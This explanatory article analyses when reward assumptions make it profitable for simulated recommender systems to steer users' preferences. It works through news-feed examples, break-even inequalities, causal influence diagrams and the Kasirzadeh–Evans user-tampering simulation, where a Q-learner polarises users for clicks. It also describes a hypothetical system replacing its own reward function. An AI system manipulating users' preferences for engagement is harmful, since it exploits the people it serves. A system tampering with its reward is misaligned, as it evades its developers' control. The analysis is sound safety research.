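# Reward assumptions that make steering simulated users profitable

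## What does it mean for a recommender to steer simulated users?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees, such as the next video, the order of a news feed or a row of products in a shop. Most of these systems learn from records of what people clicked, watched or bought. The companies that run them judge them largely by engagement, which is how much users respond to recommendations, usually measured in clicks. Some researchers warn that a recommender built to increase engagement over a long period will learn to change what its users like, for example by making them more politically extreme. Much of the evidence for this comes from simulations, in which a computer program takes the place of the users. The conclusions a simulation can support depend on how its designers programmed those users, and above all on whether they assumed that some kinds of user click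 more than others.

The warning starts from a loop in which the recommender shows an item, the user responds, and the response becomes data for the next choice. If the item also changes what the user likes, the next response reflects slightly different preferences. A simulated user's preference state, written θ, is the set of variables that determine what the user likes at a given moment. The preference dynamics are the rule by which a recommendation changes θ. Part of this loop is visible on real platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign changed users' behaviour, the recommender learned from the changed behaviour, and the rise in engagement outlasted the campaign.

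### A news feed as a decision process

Researchers usually model the loop as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation for the next. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), the state is the user together with the history of interaction, the action is the item offered, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition is the effect of the recommendation on the state. A Markov decision process also has a horizon, which here is the number of recommendations the system makes before the process ends, and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count, so a click k steps ahead has weight γ^k.

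Suppose a news app carries a general newspaper and a partisan one, and recommends ten articles in a row to one reader. The reader starts as a moderate, who clicks a general article with probability 0.4 and a partisan article with probability 0.2. The first partisan article the app shows permanently turns the reader into a partisan, whether or not the reader clicks it. A partisan clicks partisan articles with probability 0.7 and general ones with probability 0.1.

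| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| State | The record of articles shown so far and the clicks on them |
| Action | Recommend a general article or a partisan one |
| Transition | The record grows by one article and one response, with odds that depend on θ |
| Reward | 1 for a click, 0 for no click |
| Discount factor | γ = 1, so a late click counts as much as an early one |
| Horizon | 10 recommendations |

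Steering here means choosing recommendations for their effect on the user's later preferences, while giving up some immediate clicks. An app that shows ten general articles can expect 0.4 clicks from each, or 4 in total. An app that shows ten partisan articles can expect 0.2 clicks from the first and 0.7 from each of the other nine, or 6.5 in total. The first partisan article gets half the clicks a general one would, but it changes the user's preferences so that later partisan articles get more.

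The reader's preference state does not appear in the table's first row, because a real recommender has no direct record of it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos, so Alice is more likely to click an article on federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the preference state, θ, to the diagram as a hidden variable outside the formal state. Arrows run from each recommendation to the user's next θ, and from θ to the next recorded response. A recommender can exploit that path without an explicit model of opinions, so long as the click record contains enough information about them. In the ten-article example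 it does, because the record shows whether a partisan article has already appeared.

### Q-learning and the length of the view

Reinforcement learning is the family of methods by which a program finds a good policy, a rule for choosing actions, from trial and reward. Several of the simulations use one of its oldest methods, Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in a doctoral thesis. As Royal Holloway summarises the idea, the program can in principle learn optimal control without modelling the transition probabilities or expected rewards. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each standing for the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. After every step it corrects one entry:

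Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Because the term with γ includes the value of the new state, the estimate for showing a partisan article rises when it leads to a state from which many clicks follow, even if the reader ignored the article. In the example, the estimates for the first choice settle at 6.5 for the partisan article and 6.2 for the general one. The second figure assumes that the app steers one step later.

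Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the algorithm's value estimates converge to the true optimal values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and stores the values in a discrete table. The proof also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which a click record only approximates. Even so, if steering is the best policy in the simulated world, a Q-learner with enough practice should find it, so its success is mainly evidence about how the designers built that world.

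A myopic recommender maximises only the immediate response. In the formula this means γ = 0, so the backward-carrying term vanishes and the first-choice estimates become 0.2 and 0.4. The myopic app shows general articles throughout and collects 4 clicks. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain that myopic learners have no incentive to shift their users, because a shift can only improve future performance. They also found that setting γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, because some learners still pursued long-run gains once an outer training procedure selected among them by their results.

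Recommenders traditionally optimized for immediate responses, but the industry has been moving toward longer-term goals. Pinterest has deployed rewards for long-term engagement on several parts of its service, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). One of these rewards favors recommendations after which people start using the site for things beyond their established interests. A company can have ordinary reasons for wanting that, and optimizing for long-term engagement is not in itself evidence of steering.

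A myopic recommender can also change its users' preferences. Suppose the moderate reader clicked partisan articles with probability 0.45 instead of 0.2. The myopic app would then show a partisan article first, because 0.45 is more than 0.4, and the reader would still become a partisan. This is incidental drift, a preference change caused by a recommender that gains nothing from it because its objective doesn't include later clicks.

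Steering and incidental drift can produce the same partisans, so we cannot tell them apart by looking at the users afterwards. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that influence is goal-directed only if changing the effects of the system's actions would lead it to adopt a different policy. We can test this on the news app by cutting the link between articles and preferences and training it again. The long-horizon app from the original example switches to general articles, which shows that it had been steering. The myopic app with the 0.45 reader still recommends partisan articles, so its influence was incidental. The app has to be retrained because a finished policy is usually frozen and would not adapt to the change.

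### Why the users are simulated

No one can directly observe a real user's preferences, θ, so a platform has to infer them from clicks using some theory of how people choose. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give this as a main reason for working in simulation. They wanted to check whether their method recovered users' preferences correctly, and the true preferences are known only for simulated users. Old interaction logs would not have worked either, because they record how people responded to the recommender in use at the time, not how they would respond to a new one.

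The other obstacle is ethical, because testing whether a recommender will polarise people risks polarising some of them. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that experimenting with actual users "would obviously raise ethical questions", and Carroll and colleagues mention that collecting data with unsafe policies is costly and risks side effects. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) notes that live tests also need a large user base, which most researchers outside industry don't have. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) argues for simulated users because, even inside companies, live tests impose on users and slow down development.

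Simulation is routine, even in work unrelated to manipulation. For example, the recommender in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) learned from simulated users based on two datasets of real behaviour, with a click as the reward and at most 20 interactions per session. But someone has to decide how the simulated users behave. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that live experiments observe real behaviour, but only over short periods and within limits that platforms set. It adds that simulations can be used to study long-run and hypothetical effects, but that their results depend on assumptions and modelling choices.

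### Russell's argument

The best-known version of this worry is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us* reproduces the passage. Social media algorithms that select content are typically designed to maximise the probability that a user clicks. Russell argues that such an algorithm does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than simply to show people what they like. When users are more predictable, the algorithm can pick items they will probably click, which brings in more revenue. Russell also says that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. If these claims are right, a recommender can get more clicks by radicalising people, even though nobody asked it to.

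Russell described the mechanism in more detail on a World Economic Forum podcast. The algorithm represents a person only as a click history, perhaps the last hundred or thousand interactions. It learns a policy that maximises the long-term rate of clicking, so it learns to steer users towards "destinations where people are more predictable". Each nudge is small, but hundreds a day can move someone a long way. Russell acknowledged that the decisive data sit inside the companies, that outside analyses are suggestive but "not conclusive", and that the claim that algorithms have learned to manipulate people holds "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". The claim therefore depends heavily on what those models assume.

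The passage in the book also lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. A sceptical reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones do. The post argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would probably be negligible compared with noise and the much larger gain from matching people's present tastes. It also points out that a recommender can raise later clicks by introducing someone to a channel they had never heard of, which informs them without necessarily changing what they want.

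### Two assumptions in one argument

Russell's argument depends on two assumptions. The first, preference dynamics, is that recommendations change preferences. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls this the plasticity of human preferences and worries that a machine could gradually mould them into forms that are easier to satisfy.

The phrase "easier to satisfy" introduces the second assumption, reward coupling. The best attainable click rate, m(θ), is the highest expected click rate that any available item can get from a user in preference state θ. In the news example, m is 0.4 for the moderate and 0.7 for the partisan. Reward coupling is the assumption that m(θ) differs between preference states, so that a recommender can get more clicks from some kinds of user than from others. Carroll and colleagues suggest two ways this could arise: there may be more content for some tastes than for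 others, or strong preferences may produce more engagement than neutral ones. Russell's own explanation is that some users are more predictable. This also requires that there be something they predictably click, since a person who ignores every article is perfectly predictable but produces no reward.

Russell came close to saying so in a bracketed aside, where he allows that there may be articles die-hard centrists are likely to click, though it is hard to imagine what they would be. The whole argument that recommenders radicalise users depends on that aside. If such articles existed, and centrists clicked them as reliably as extremists click theirs, then m(θ) would be the same at the centre as at the edges, and a recommender would gain no clicks by moving anyone outwards.

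In the ten-article example, steering gains clicks only if recommendations can change the reader's preferences and partisans click partisan articles more often than moderates click general ones. If preferences can change but both groups click at the same rate of 0.4, converting the reader yields 0.2 + 9 × 0.4 = 3.8 clicks, against 4 for leaving the reader alone. If partisans click with probability 0.7 as before, but a moderate stays a moderate whatever the app shows, one partisan article followed by nine general ones also yields 3.8 clicks.

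The two assumptions also need different evidence. Preference dynamics concerns how a person changes over time, so testing it requires following people who receive different recommendations. Reward coupling concerns differences between people with different preferences, so click data can provide evidence about it even if nobody's preferences change. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), for example, users at the political extremes engaged more than those in the middle. Simulations tend to combine the two assumptions. In the model of *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), most simulated opinions ended up more extreme than they began, and recommendations also got more clicks when opinions were extreme. When a simulated recommender learns to polarise its users, a reader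 who sees only the final opinions could easily attribute the result to preference dynamics and overlook the difference in click rates.

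## When does a reward make steering profitable?

A short calculation shows how much depends on the difference in click rates. Let r(a, θ) be the expected click rate of item a for a user in preference state θ, so that the best attainable click rate, m(θ), is its largest value among the available items. In a session of h recommendations, the recommender shows items a₁ to aₕ while the user passes through states θ₁ to θₕ. The expected number of clicks is the sum of r(aₜ, θₜ) over the session, and we can split it into two parts:

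expected clicks = Σ m(θₜ) − Σ [ m(θₜ) − r(aₜ, θₜ) ]

The first sum depends only on which preference states the user passes through. The second counts the clicks the recommender loses by showing anything other than the best-fitting item, so it can't be negative. A recommender that steers accepts a larger second sum to raise the first. If chance affects the user's path, both sums are averages over the possible paths.

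### When every preference state pays the same

Suppose that m(θ) has the same value, m, in every state the user could reach. The first sum is then h × m whatever the recommender does. The recommender can affect only the second sum, and if θ is known, it can keep that sum at zero by always showing the best-fitting item. No policy can yield more than h × m, and a policy that steers yields h × m minus the clicks it gives up along the way. This is why converting the reader in the news example yielded 3.8 clicks instead of 4 when both kinds of reader clicked at 0.4. Showing the first partisan article lost 0.2 clicks, and the later articles did not make up for the loss.

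The argument doesn't depend on the preference dynamics. Steering would gain nothing even if users polarised after one article, drifted at random or responded to everything they had ever seen. Discounting doesn't make steering profitable either, because it multiplies each step's clicks by a weight that is the same for every policy.

A user's preferences can still drift incidentally in such a world, because the best-fitting item may change them. If two items fit equally well and one radicalises people, the reward gives the recommender no reason to prefer either. The argument also depends on the recommender being able to observe θ, good items not running out and users not leaving. If any of these assumptions fails, the recommender may again have a reason to steer.

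### The break-even point

Now let m vary. A user starts in a state with best attainable rate m₀, and the recommender can move the user to a state with rate m₁ by showing k items that get clicks at an average rate of c. Leaving the user alone earns h × m₀. Steering earns k × c during the shift and (h − k) × m₁ afterwards. It comes out ahead when

k(m₀ − c) < (h − k)(m₁ − m₀)

The left side is the number of clicks lost during the shift, and the right side is the number gained over the rest of the session. For example, in a session of 30 recommendations with m₀ = 0.4, m₁ = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the expected number of clicks without steering is 12.

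| Steps spent steering (k) | Clicks while steering | Clicks afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 10.5 |

Steering is profitable for any k below 12. The recommender could spend more than a third of the session showing articles the user almost never clicks and still get more total reward than it would without steering. Rearranging the inequality shows that steering is profitable when k/h, the share of the session spent steering, is less than (m₁ − m₀)/(m₁ − c), which here is 0.2/0.5, or 40%.

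That limit shrinks quickly as the two rates approach each other. If m₁ is 0.42 instead of 0.6, steering increases clicks only if a single item converts the user, and it then adds 0.28 clicks to the original 12. Click rates will rarely be exactly equal outside a simulation, but if no reachable state is better than the starting one by more than some small amount δ, steering can't add more than δ clicks per recommendation. Nearly equal rates therefore leave only a small incentive to steer in a session of fixed length.

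The inequality also assumes that steering always works and that its effect lasts. If steering works only half the time and otherwise leaves the user at m₀, the expected gain halves, and the longest worthwhile effort in the 30-step example falls from 11 steps to 7. The gain shrinks further if the user drifts back to the old preferences. Discounting also limits how long steering can take. In an endless session with the same click rates, steering is profitable only if γ^k is greater than (m₀ − c)/(m₁ − c), which is 0.6. It can last at most 4 steps with γ = 0.9 and 50 with γ = 0.99, and it is never profitable for a myopic recommender.

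*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for AI systems in general. A system has an incentive to influence someone only if the eventual increase in reward is larger than the reward given up by doing so. In the paper's example, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's first exposure to conspiracy content scores −100 because he hates it, and each later exposure scores +100 because he has come to love it. The best policy is to convert Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. The inequality gives the same threshold if doing nothing scores zero.

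Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about long horizons for a person with two possible preference states, where one particular action moves the person irreversibly from the first to the second. If the average reward attainable after the move is higher than the best average without it, then every optimal policy will influence the person once the horizon is long enough. This is because, as the inequality shows, the reward given up to make the move is fixed, while the gain grows with every extra step. With m₁ = 0.42 and a six-step shift, for example, steering becomes profitable once the session is longer than 96 recommendations.

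They describe the conditions for this result as weak. For recommenders, though, one of those conditions is reward coupling, meaning that the new state yields more reward than the old one. The theorem shows that a small difference in click rates is enough if the session is long, but it gives no reason to expect a difference in the first place.

### From a profitable policy to a learned one

Reward coupling alone does not produce a recommender that steers. The preference dynamics must also be able to take the user from their starting state to the higher-reward state, so only the values of m(θ) at reachable states matter. The length of the path between the starting state and the higher-reward state is k.

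The horizon also has to be long enough for the system to complete the shift and profit from it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system whose horizon is shorter than the shift can't complete it during training. In the 30-step example, shortening the session to ten steps would make an eleven-step shift impossible, and with 20 steps the shift would be possible but would lose clicks.

Finally, training has to find the steering policy. This can be hard, because steering earns more clicks only when the recommender gets both halves of the plan right. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates the problem with a combination lock that opens only when both dials read 9. If the first dial is on 8, the setting of the second makes no difference. Suppose that early in training the news app shows one partisan article and then goes back to general ones. The reader is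 now a partisan, who clicks general articles with probability 0.1, so the app collects 0.2 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.1 clicks instead of 4. Training on this result discourages showing the first partisan article, even though doing so would earn 6.5 clicks if the app kept showing partisan articles.

Long shifts are also hard to discover by chance. If a shift requires showing a particular one of three items eleven times in a row, a learner that chooses at random will start a session that way about once in 177,000 sessions.

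Kasirzadeh and Evans used tabular Q-learning in their simulation because it comes with a convergence guarantee. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, is more practical at industrial scale, but it might have settled on a good policy that left users alone even when exploiting them would have earned more reward.

A simulation therefore guarantees steering by construction only when all four conditions hold: some user state yields more reward, the recommender can move users into it, the horizon is long enough to make up for the reward lost in moving them, and the learning method reliably finds the best policy. When designers supply all four, anyone could work out the outcome by hand. If the learning method has no such guarantee, the run can show whether it finds a profitable plan that starts with a loss, but not whether that plan would be profitable with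 real users.

### Causal influence diagrams

AI safety researchers often study this question with diagrams instead of click rates. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and cannot form a loop. Decision nodes represent the choices a system makes, utility nodes represent what it is trying to maximise, and structure nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows information the system has when it chooses.

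In their recommender example, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, since some posts are more clickable than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks in turn. The diagram therefore contains the path

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues use such paths to identify what they call an instrumental control incentive, which means that a system can affect its reward through some variable X. Suppose the system makes its best choice, but X alone turns out as it would have under a different choice, d. If the expected reward changes, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols, E[U with X as under d] ≠ E[U], where U is the total reward, and this must hold for every optimal policy. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes the same idea with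 two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects the reward.

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. A recommender can therefore have an incentive to control a user's opinions only if its content affects those opinions and the opinions affect its objective. Removing either link removes the incentive. Since designers can do little about the first link, Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the second by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't increase the reward.

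In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend this approach to long sequences of decisions. They call a user's preferences "delicate" because it's hard to specify a good reward for them and easy to do harm by manipulating them. Their method trains a system only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through those preferences. This prevents steering, but they warn that the system can still change preferences systematically as a side effect.

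### Why the arrows are not enough

The criterion works well for ruling incentives out, because no choice of numbers can create an incentive without a path. When a path exists, the theorem guarantees only that some choice of numbers would create an incentive. The proof constructs the reward coupling itself, by making every variable on the path copy the one before it so that the reward equals the decision.

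Reward coupling requires that a user's opinions affect which articles the user clicks, and that click rates still differ across opinions after the recommender has found the best article for each one. The first condition, the arrow from opinions to clicks, is easy to mistake for reward coupling, but it holds in any world where recommendation is worth doing.

A two-article version of the news app shows the difference. The app chooses the first article freely, then picks whichever second article best fits the resulting reader. A moderate reader still clicks a general article with probability 0.4 and a partisan one with probability 0.2. The diagram stays the same, and only the partisan reader's highest click rate varies.

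| Partisan's best click rate | Clicks if general article first | Clicks if partisan article first | Control incentive on opinion? | Does the app steer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No | No |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes | No |

When both kinds of reader have a best rate of 0.4, the incentive disappears although every arrow is still in place. If the partisan's best rate is 0.5, there is an incentive but no steering. The app would gain if it could show the general article and still have the reader become a partisan, since it would then get 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 clicks. But the only way to convert the reader loses 0.2 clicks and gains 0.1. The definition covers whether the reader's opinion matters to the reward, whereas the break-even inequality tests whether changing that opinion gains more clicks than it loses.

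At 0.3 the incentive reverses, because the app does better if the reader stays moderate. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as a more realistic example. It gets more clicks at first but leaves users disillusioned and less responsive later, so a myopic recommender shows it and one that plans further ahead avoids it. They add that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A recommender with a long horizon pushes users towards whichever states yield the most reward, so a designer who gave moderates the highest click rate could get a recommender that pulls partisans back to the centre.

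The researchers who developed the diagrams acknowledge these limits. Everitt and colleagues write that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives, and Carey says that doing so requires detailed knowledge of how strongly the variables affect one another. Carey also observes that nobody has established how often an incentive exists when a diagram allows one. One possible approach is to adapt the proof that variables connected in a causal graph are almost always statistically dependent. If that worked, the row with equal rates would be a rare coincidence, and an incentive would almost always exist when a diagram allows one. That incentive could still be too weak to make steering profitable, or could favour leaving users as they are.

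Whether a reward makes steering profitable can depend on what we count as the agent. Carey models a Q-learner in two ways. If the agent is the whole learner, choosing actions to maximise reward, it can have an incentive to control future states. If the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate in the table, its effect on future states counts as a side effect. The physical system and its effect on the user are the same in both cases.

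Kasirzadeh and Evans apply the criterion to media recommenders and find the same path through the user's hidden preferences. They write that the criterion indicates only the "possible presence" of an instrumental goal, because a goal requires both that the recommender can influence preferences and that doing so increases expected reward. They define user tampering as influencing users' preferences as a means to more engagement. It is "learnable" when such a goal exists, and a recommender "exploits" it only if retraining without the link from recommendations to preferences would change its policy, as in the earlier test of the news app.

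In their conclusion, they go further and describe user tampering as learnable in practically all leading recommenders that use reinforcement learning. The path alone can't support this claim, because it would exist even if every kind of user clicked equally often. They also need evidence that some preferences lead to more reward than others, and in their experiment that difference comes from the rules they wrote for their simulated users.

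## Why did the Q-learner in the user-tampering study polarise its users?

Kasirzadeh and Evans circulated their study in 2021 and published it in August 2023 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. In their simulation, a recommender learned to show left-wing users right-wing articles. The users rarely clicked these articles, but seeing them made the users click left-wing articles more often afterwards. The simulation is small enough to check by hand, and one of its rules accounts for the result.

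### The simulated users

The recommender picks 30 political articles in a row for one user. Each article comes from one of three sources, one consistently left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. A click earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts for about 97% as much as a click on the first.

A user's preference state, θ, consists of their probabilities of clicking a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender on five users and tested it on four others.

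| User | Left | Centre | Right | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Training |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 | Training |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Training |
| Extreme left | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Unseen |
| Left anti-centrist | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Unseen |

Each left-wing user in the table also has a right-wing mirror image, with the first and last numbers swapped.

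The recommender has no access to θ. Its state consists of six counts, which record how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. There are just under two million possible states, few enough for tabular Q-learning to store an estimate for every source in every state. The method's convergence proof doesn't cover this case, because the counts leave out the order of events. For example, a click on a left-wing article is weaker evidence of a strongly left-wing user if several right-wing articles had already raised that user's click rate.

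The simulated users' preferences change under a single rule. Whenever the recommender shows a right-wing article to a left-wing user, the simulation multiplies the user's probability of clicking left-wing articles by a number p, which Kasirzadeh and Evans call the polarisation factor. They draw p from a uniform distribution between 1.01 and 1.10, so it averages 1.055. The rule applies whether or not the user clicks the article, and it works the same way for right-wing users who see left-wing articles. The experiments cap every click probability at 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the cap as arbitrary and say they added it because users who clicked every article from their own side would be implausible.

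The rule draws on a 2018 Twitter experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which exposed people to opposing political views. According to *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, seeing more liberal content made Republicans more conservative, but Democrats didn't shift to the left after seeing right-leaning content. The simulation applies the effect to users on both the left and the right. Researchers also disagree about whether opposing views polarise people. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites a field experiment in which opposing news on Facebook reduced affective polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* found no measurable change in attitudes among 23,377 users who saw less from like-minded sources and more from the other side.

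### What the recommender learned

Each training session used one of the five users, chosen at random. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran 10,000 evaluation sessions with each user, and plotted how often the recommender chose each source at each step and how many clicks it had collected by then.

With the two left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying out centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed which side each user was on. For roughly the next quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users click them only one time in ten. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users now clicked more often than at the start.

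The Q-learner did the opposite with right-wing users, polarising them with left-wing articles, so it was not pushing everyone in one direction. Every session starts from the same empty record, so the recommender can treat users differently only after they have responded.

The centrist received articles from the three sources roughly in proportion to the initial click probabilities. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as further evidence that the recommender had learned which users it could influence. The result also suggests that the policy was imperfect, or that the recommender often failed to identify the user. A recommender that had identified the centrist would show only centrist articles, because they get twice as many clicks as the others.

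The recommender also profiled the four unseen users, polarised them, and then showed them articles from their own side. This shows that the policy works for starting probabilities that did not occur in training. But the unseen users followed the same polarisation rule as the training users, so the test could not show how the recommender would treat people who react differently to opposing articles.

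### What counts as tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans define learnable tampering by a recommender's situation and exploited tampering by its behaviour. A recommender with an instrumental goal to change θ could learn to tamper, but it won't necessarily do so.

Formally, the recommender exploits user tampering if its learned policy, π, differs in at least one state from π′, the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. In the simulation, π′ would come from a second recommender trained with the polarisation rule switched off.

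The user-tampering study also distinguishes user tampering from reward-function tampering, an older problem in AI safety. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues loosely define reward-function tampering as inappropriately influencing a system's given reward function in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In one of their hypothetical examples, a system that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that is always at its maximum. They suggest that social media algorithms may already be tampering with their reward process, if Russell is right that these algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes.

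Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with this classification and call user tampering a form of "transition" tampering, after the transition function, which gives the probability of moving from one state to the next. The reward function in a recommender is a fixed rule that turns recorded events into numbers, such as 1 for a click. The user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward, but polarising the user doesn't change the rule. The user is part of the environment, and θ affects how likely each response is. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) cites the study but loses this distinction, describing user tampering as a system manipulating its reward function or feedback mechanisms.

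The distinction affects which remedies can work. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider four that Everitt and colleagues proposed for reward-function tampering. Three require that the hidden quantity the system is learning about doesn't affect the next state. A recommender can't meet this condition because its state is a record of clicks, which depend on the user's preferences, and it has nothing to learn from without that record.

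The remaining remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the original user predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user became interested in politics independently of the recommender and started clicking the few political articles that appeared, the recommender would still show very few, because the model describes the user's earlier tastes. To fix this, designers would need a way to tell natural changes in taste from those the recommender caused.

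The simulation's fixed reward function gives a reward of 1 for every click, regardless of which user makes it, so a polarised user can generate more reward only by clicking more often.

### Where the extra clicks come from

In the theoretical part of their paper, Kasirzadeh and Evans write that a recommender may have an instrumental goal to influence users "if the agent stands to generate higher amounts of reward" from people with particular interests. The polarisation rule in their simulation meets this condition by coupling reward to users' interests.

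Under the rule, each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user raises the user's probability of clicking left-wing articles, without lowering the other two probabilities. Since left-wing articles are already the user's favourites, the best attainable click rate, m(θ), rises too, until it reaches 0.75. It starts at 0.4 for the strong-left user and 0.3 for the moderate-left user. The centrist's rate stays at 0.4 because the rule doesn't apply to centrists. A recommender in this simulation therefore can't radicalise someone from the centre, which is the change that Russell's argument would lead us to expect.

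The model represents a user's opinions only through the three click probabilities. A left-wing user can become more left-wing only by becoming more likely to click left-wing articles, so the model can't represent a user whose views harden while their reading habits stay the same. The Twitter experiment's finding concerned the positions people took, so the link from a firmer position to a higher click rate comes from the model's design.

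The table shows how this affects the expected clicks from the strong-left user, ignoring the small discount. The calculation assumes that p is always 1.1, that the recommender has already identified the user, and that it shows some number of right-wing articles before switching to left-wing ones for the rest of the session.

| Right-wing articles shown first | Left-wing click rate afterwards | Expected clicks in the session |
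|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 12.86 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 14.67 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 16.61 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 17.95 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 16.00 |

Seven right-wing articles bring the user to the cap, and any more are wasted recommendations. The recommender ends the session with about 50% more clicks than it would have got from left-wing articles alone.

With p at its average of 1.055, the gain is smaller. The best plan is then to start with 11 right-wing articles, which yields about 14.8 clicks instead of 12. The gain disappears at lower values of p. Starting with one right-wing article gives 0.1 + 29 × 0.4 × p clicks, which exceeds 12 only if p is above about 1.026. If each opposing article raised the click rate by 2%, the recommender would get the most clicks by showing the strong-left user only left-wing articles. Even with p at 1.055, polarising this user would not increase total clicks in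 a session of fewer than 15 recommendations.

The same calculation gives thresholds of about 1.023 for the moderate-left user, 1.031 for the extreme-left user and 1.015 for the left anti-centrist. All are below 1.055, so polarising the unseen users was profitable for the same reason as polarising the training users.

We can predict roughly how long the polarising phase should last. If the recommender spends the first 7 of its 30 recommendations on profiling, it has 23 left. With p at 1.055, the best use of them for both the strong-left and the moderate-left user is to show seven or eight articles from the opposing side and then switch to the user's own. That makes the polarising phase about a quarter of the session, as Kasirzadeh and Evans found.

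The Q-learner still had to find this plan from click counts alone, and showing the right-wing articles reduced its reward before increasing it. But the plan produced a net gain in reward because of the numbers in the polarisation rule.

### The same polarisation without the extra clicks

With a small change to the rule, users could become more polarised without clicking more. Suppose that a right-wing article left a left-wing user's interest in left-wing articles unchanged but divided the probabilities of clicking centrist and right-wing articles by p. The user would then become more partisan by losing interest in centrist and right-wing articles.

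The new rule affects clicks very differently from the original rule, but on one natural measure it polarises the strong-left user about as much. At the start, the user is four times as likely to click a left-wing article as a right-wing one. With p at 1.1, seven right-wing articles raise that ratio to 7.8 under the new rule and to 7.5 under the original, where it would also be 7.8 without the cap.

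| Right-wing articles shown first | Expected clicks, original rule | Expected clicks, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 12.86 | 11.70 |
| 3 | 14.67 | 11.07 |
| 5 | 16.61 | 10.42 |
| 7 | 17.95 | 9.74 |

Under the new rule, each right-wing article replaces a left-wing one that would have earned 0.4 clicks, and the left-wing articles that follow earn no more than before. The user's best attainable click rate stays at 0.4 whatever the recommender shows, so no policy can get more than 12 clicks. Making p larger doesn't help, because it polarises the user faster and lowers the clicks on right-wing articles further.

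A recommender that doesn't yet know the user might still show a few opposing articles early on, to find out which side the user prefers. But it would have no reason to spend a quarter of the session on them after the user's responses had made that preference clear.

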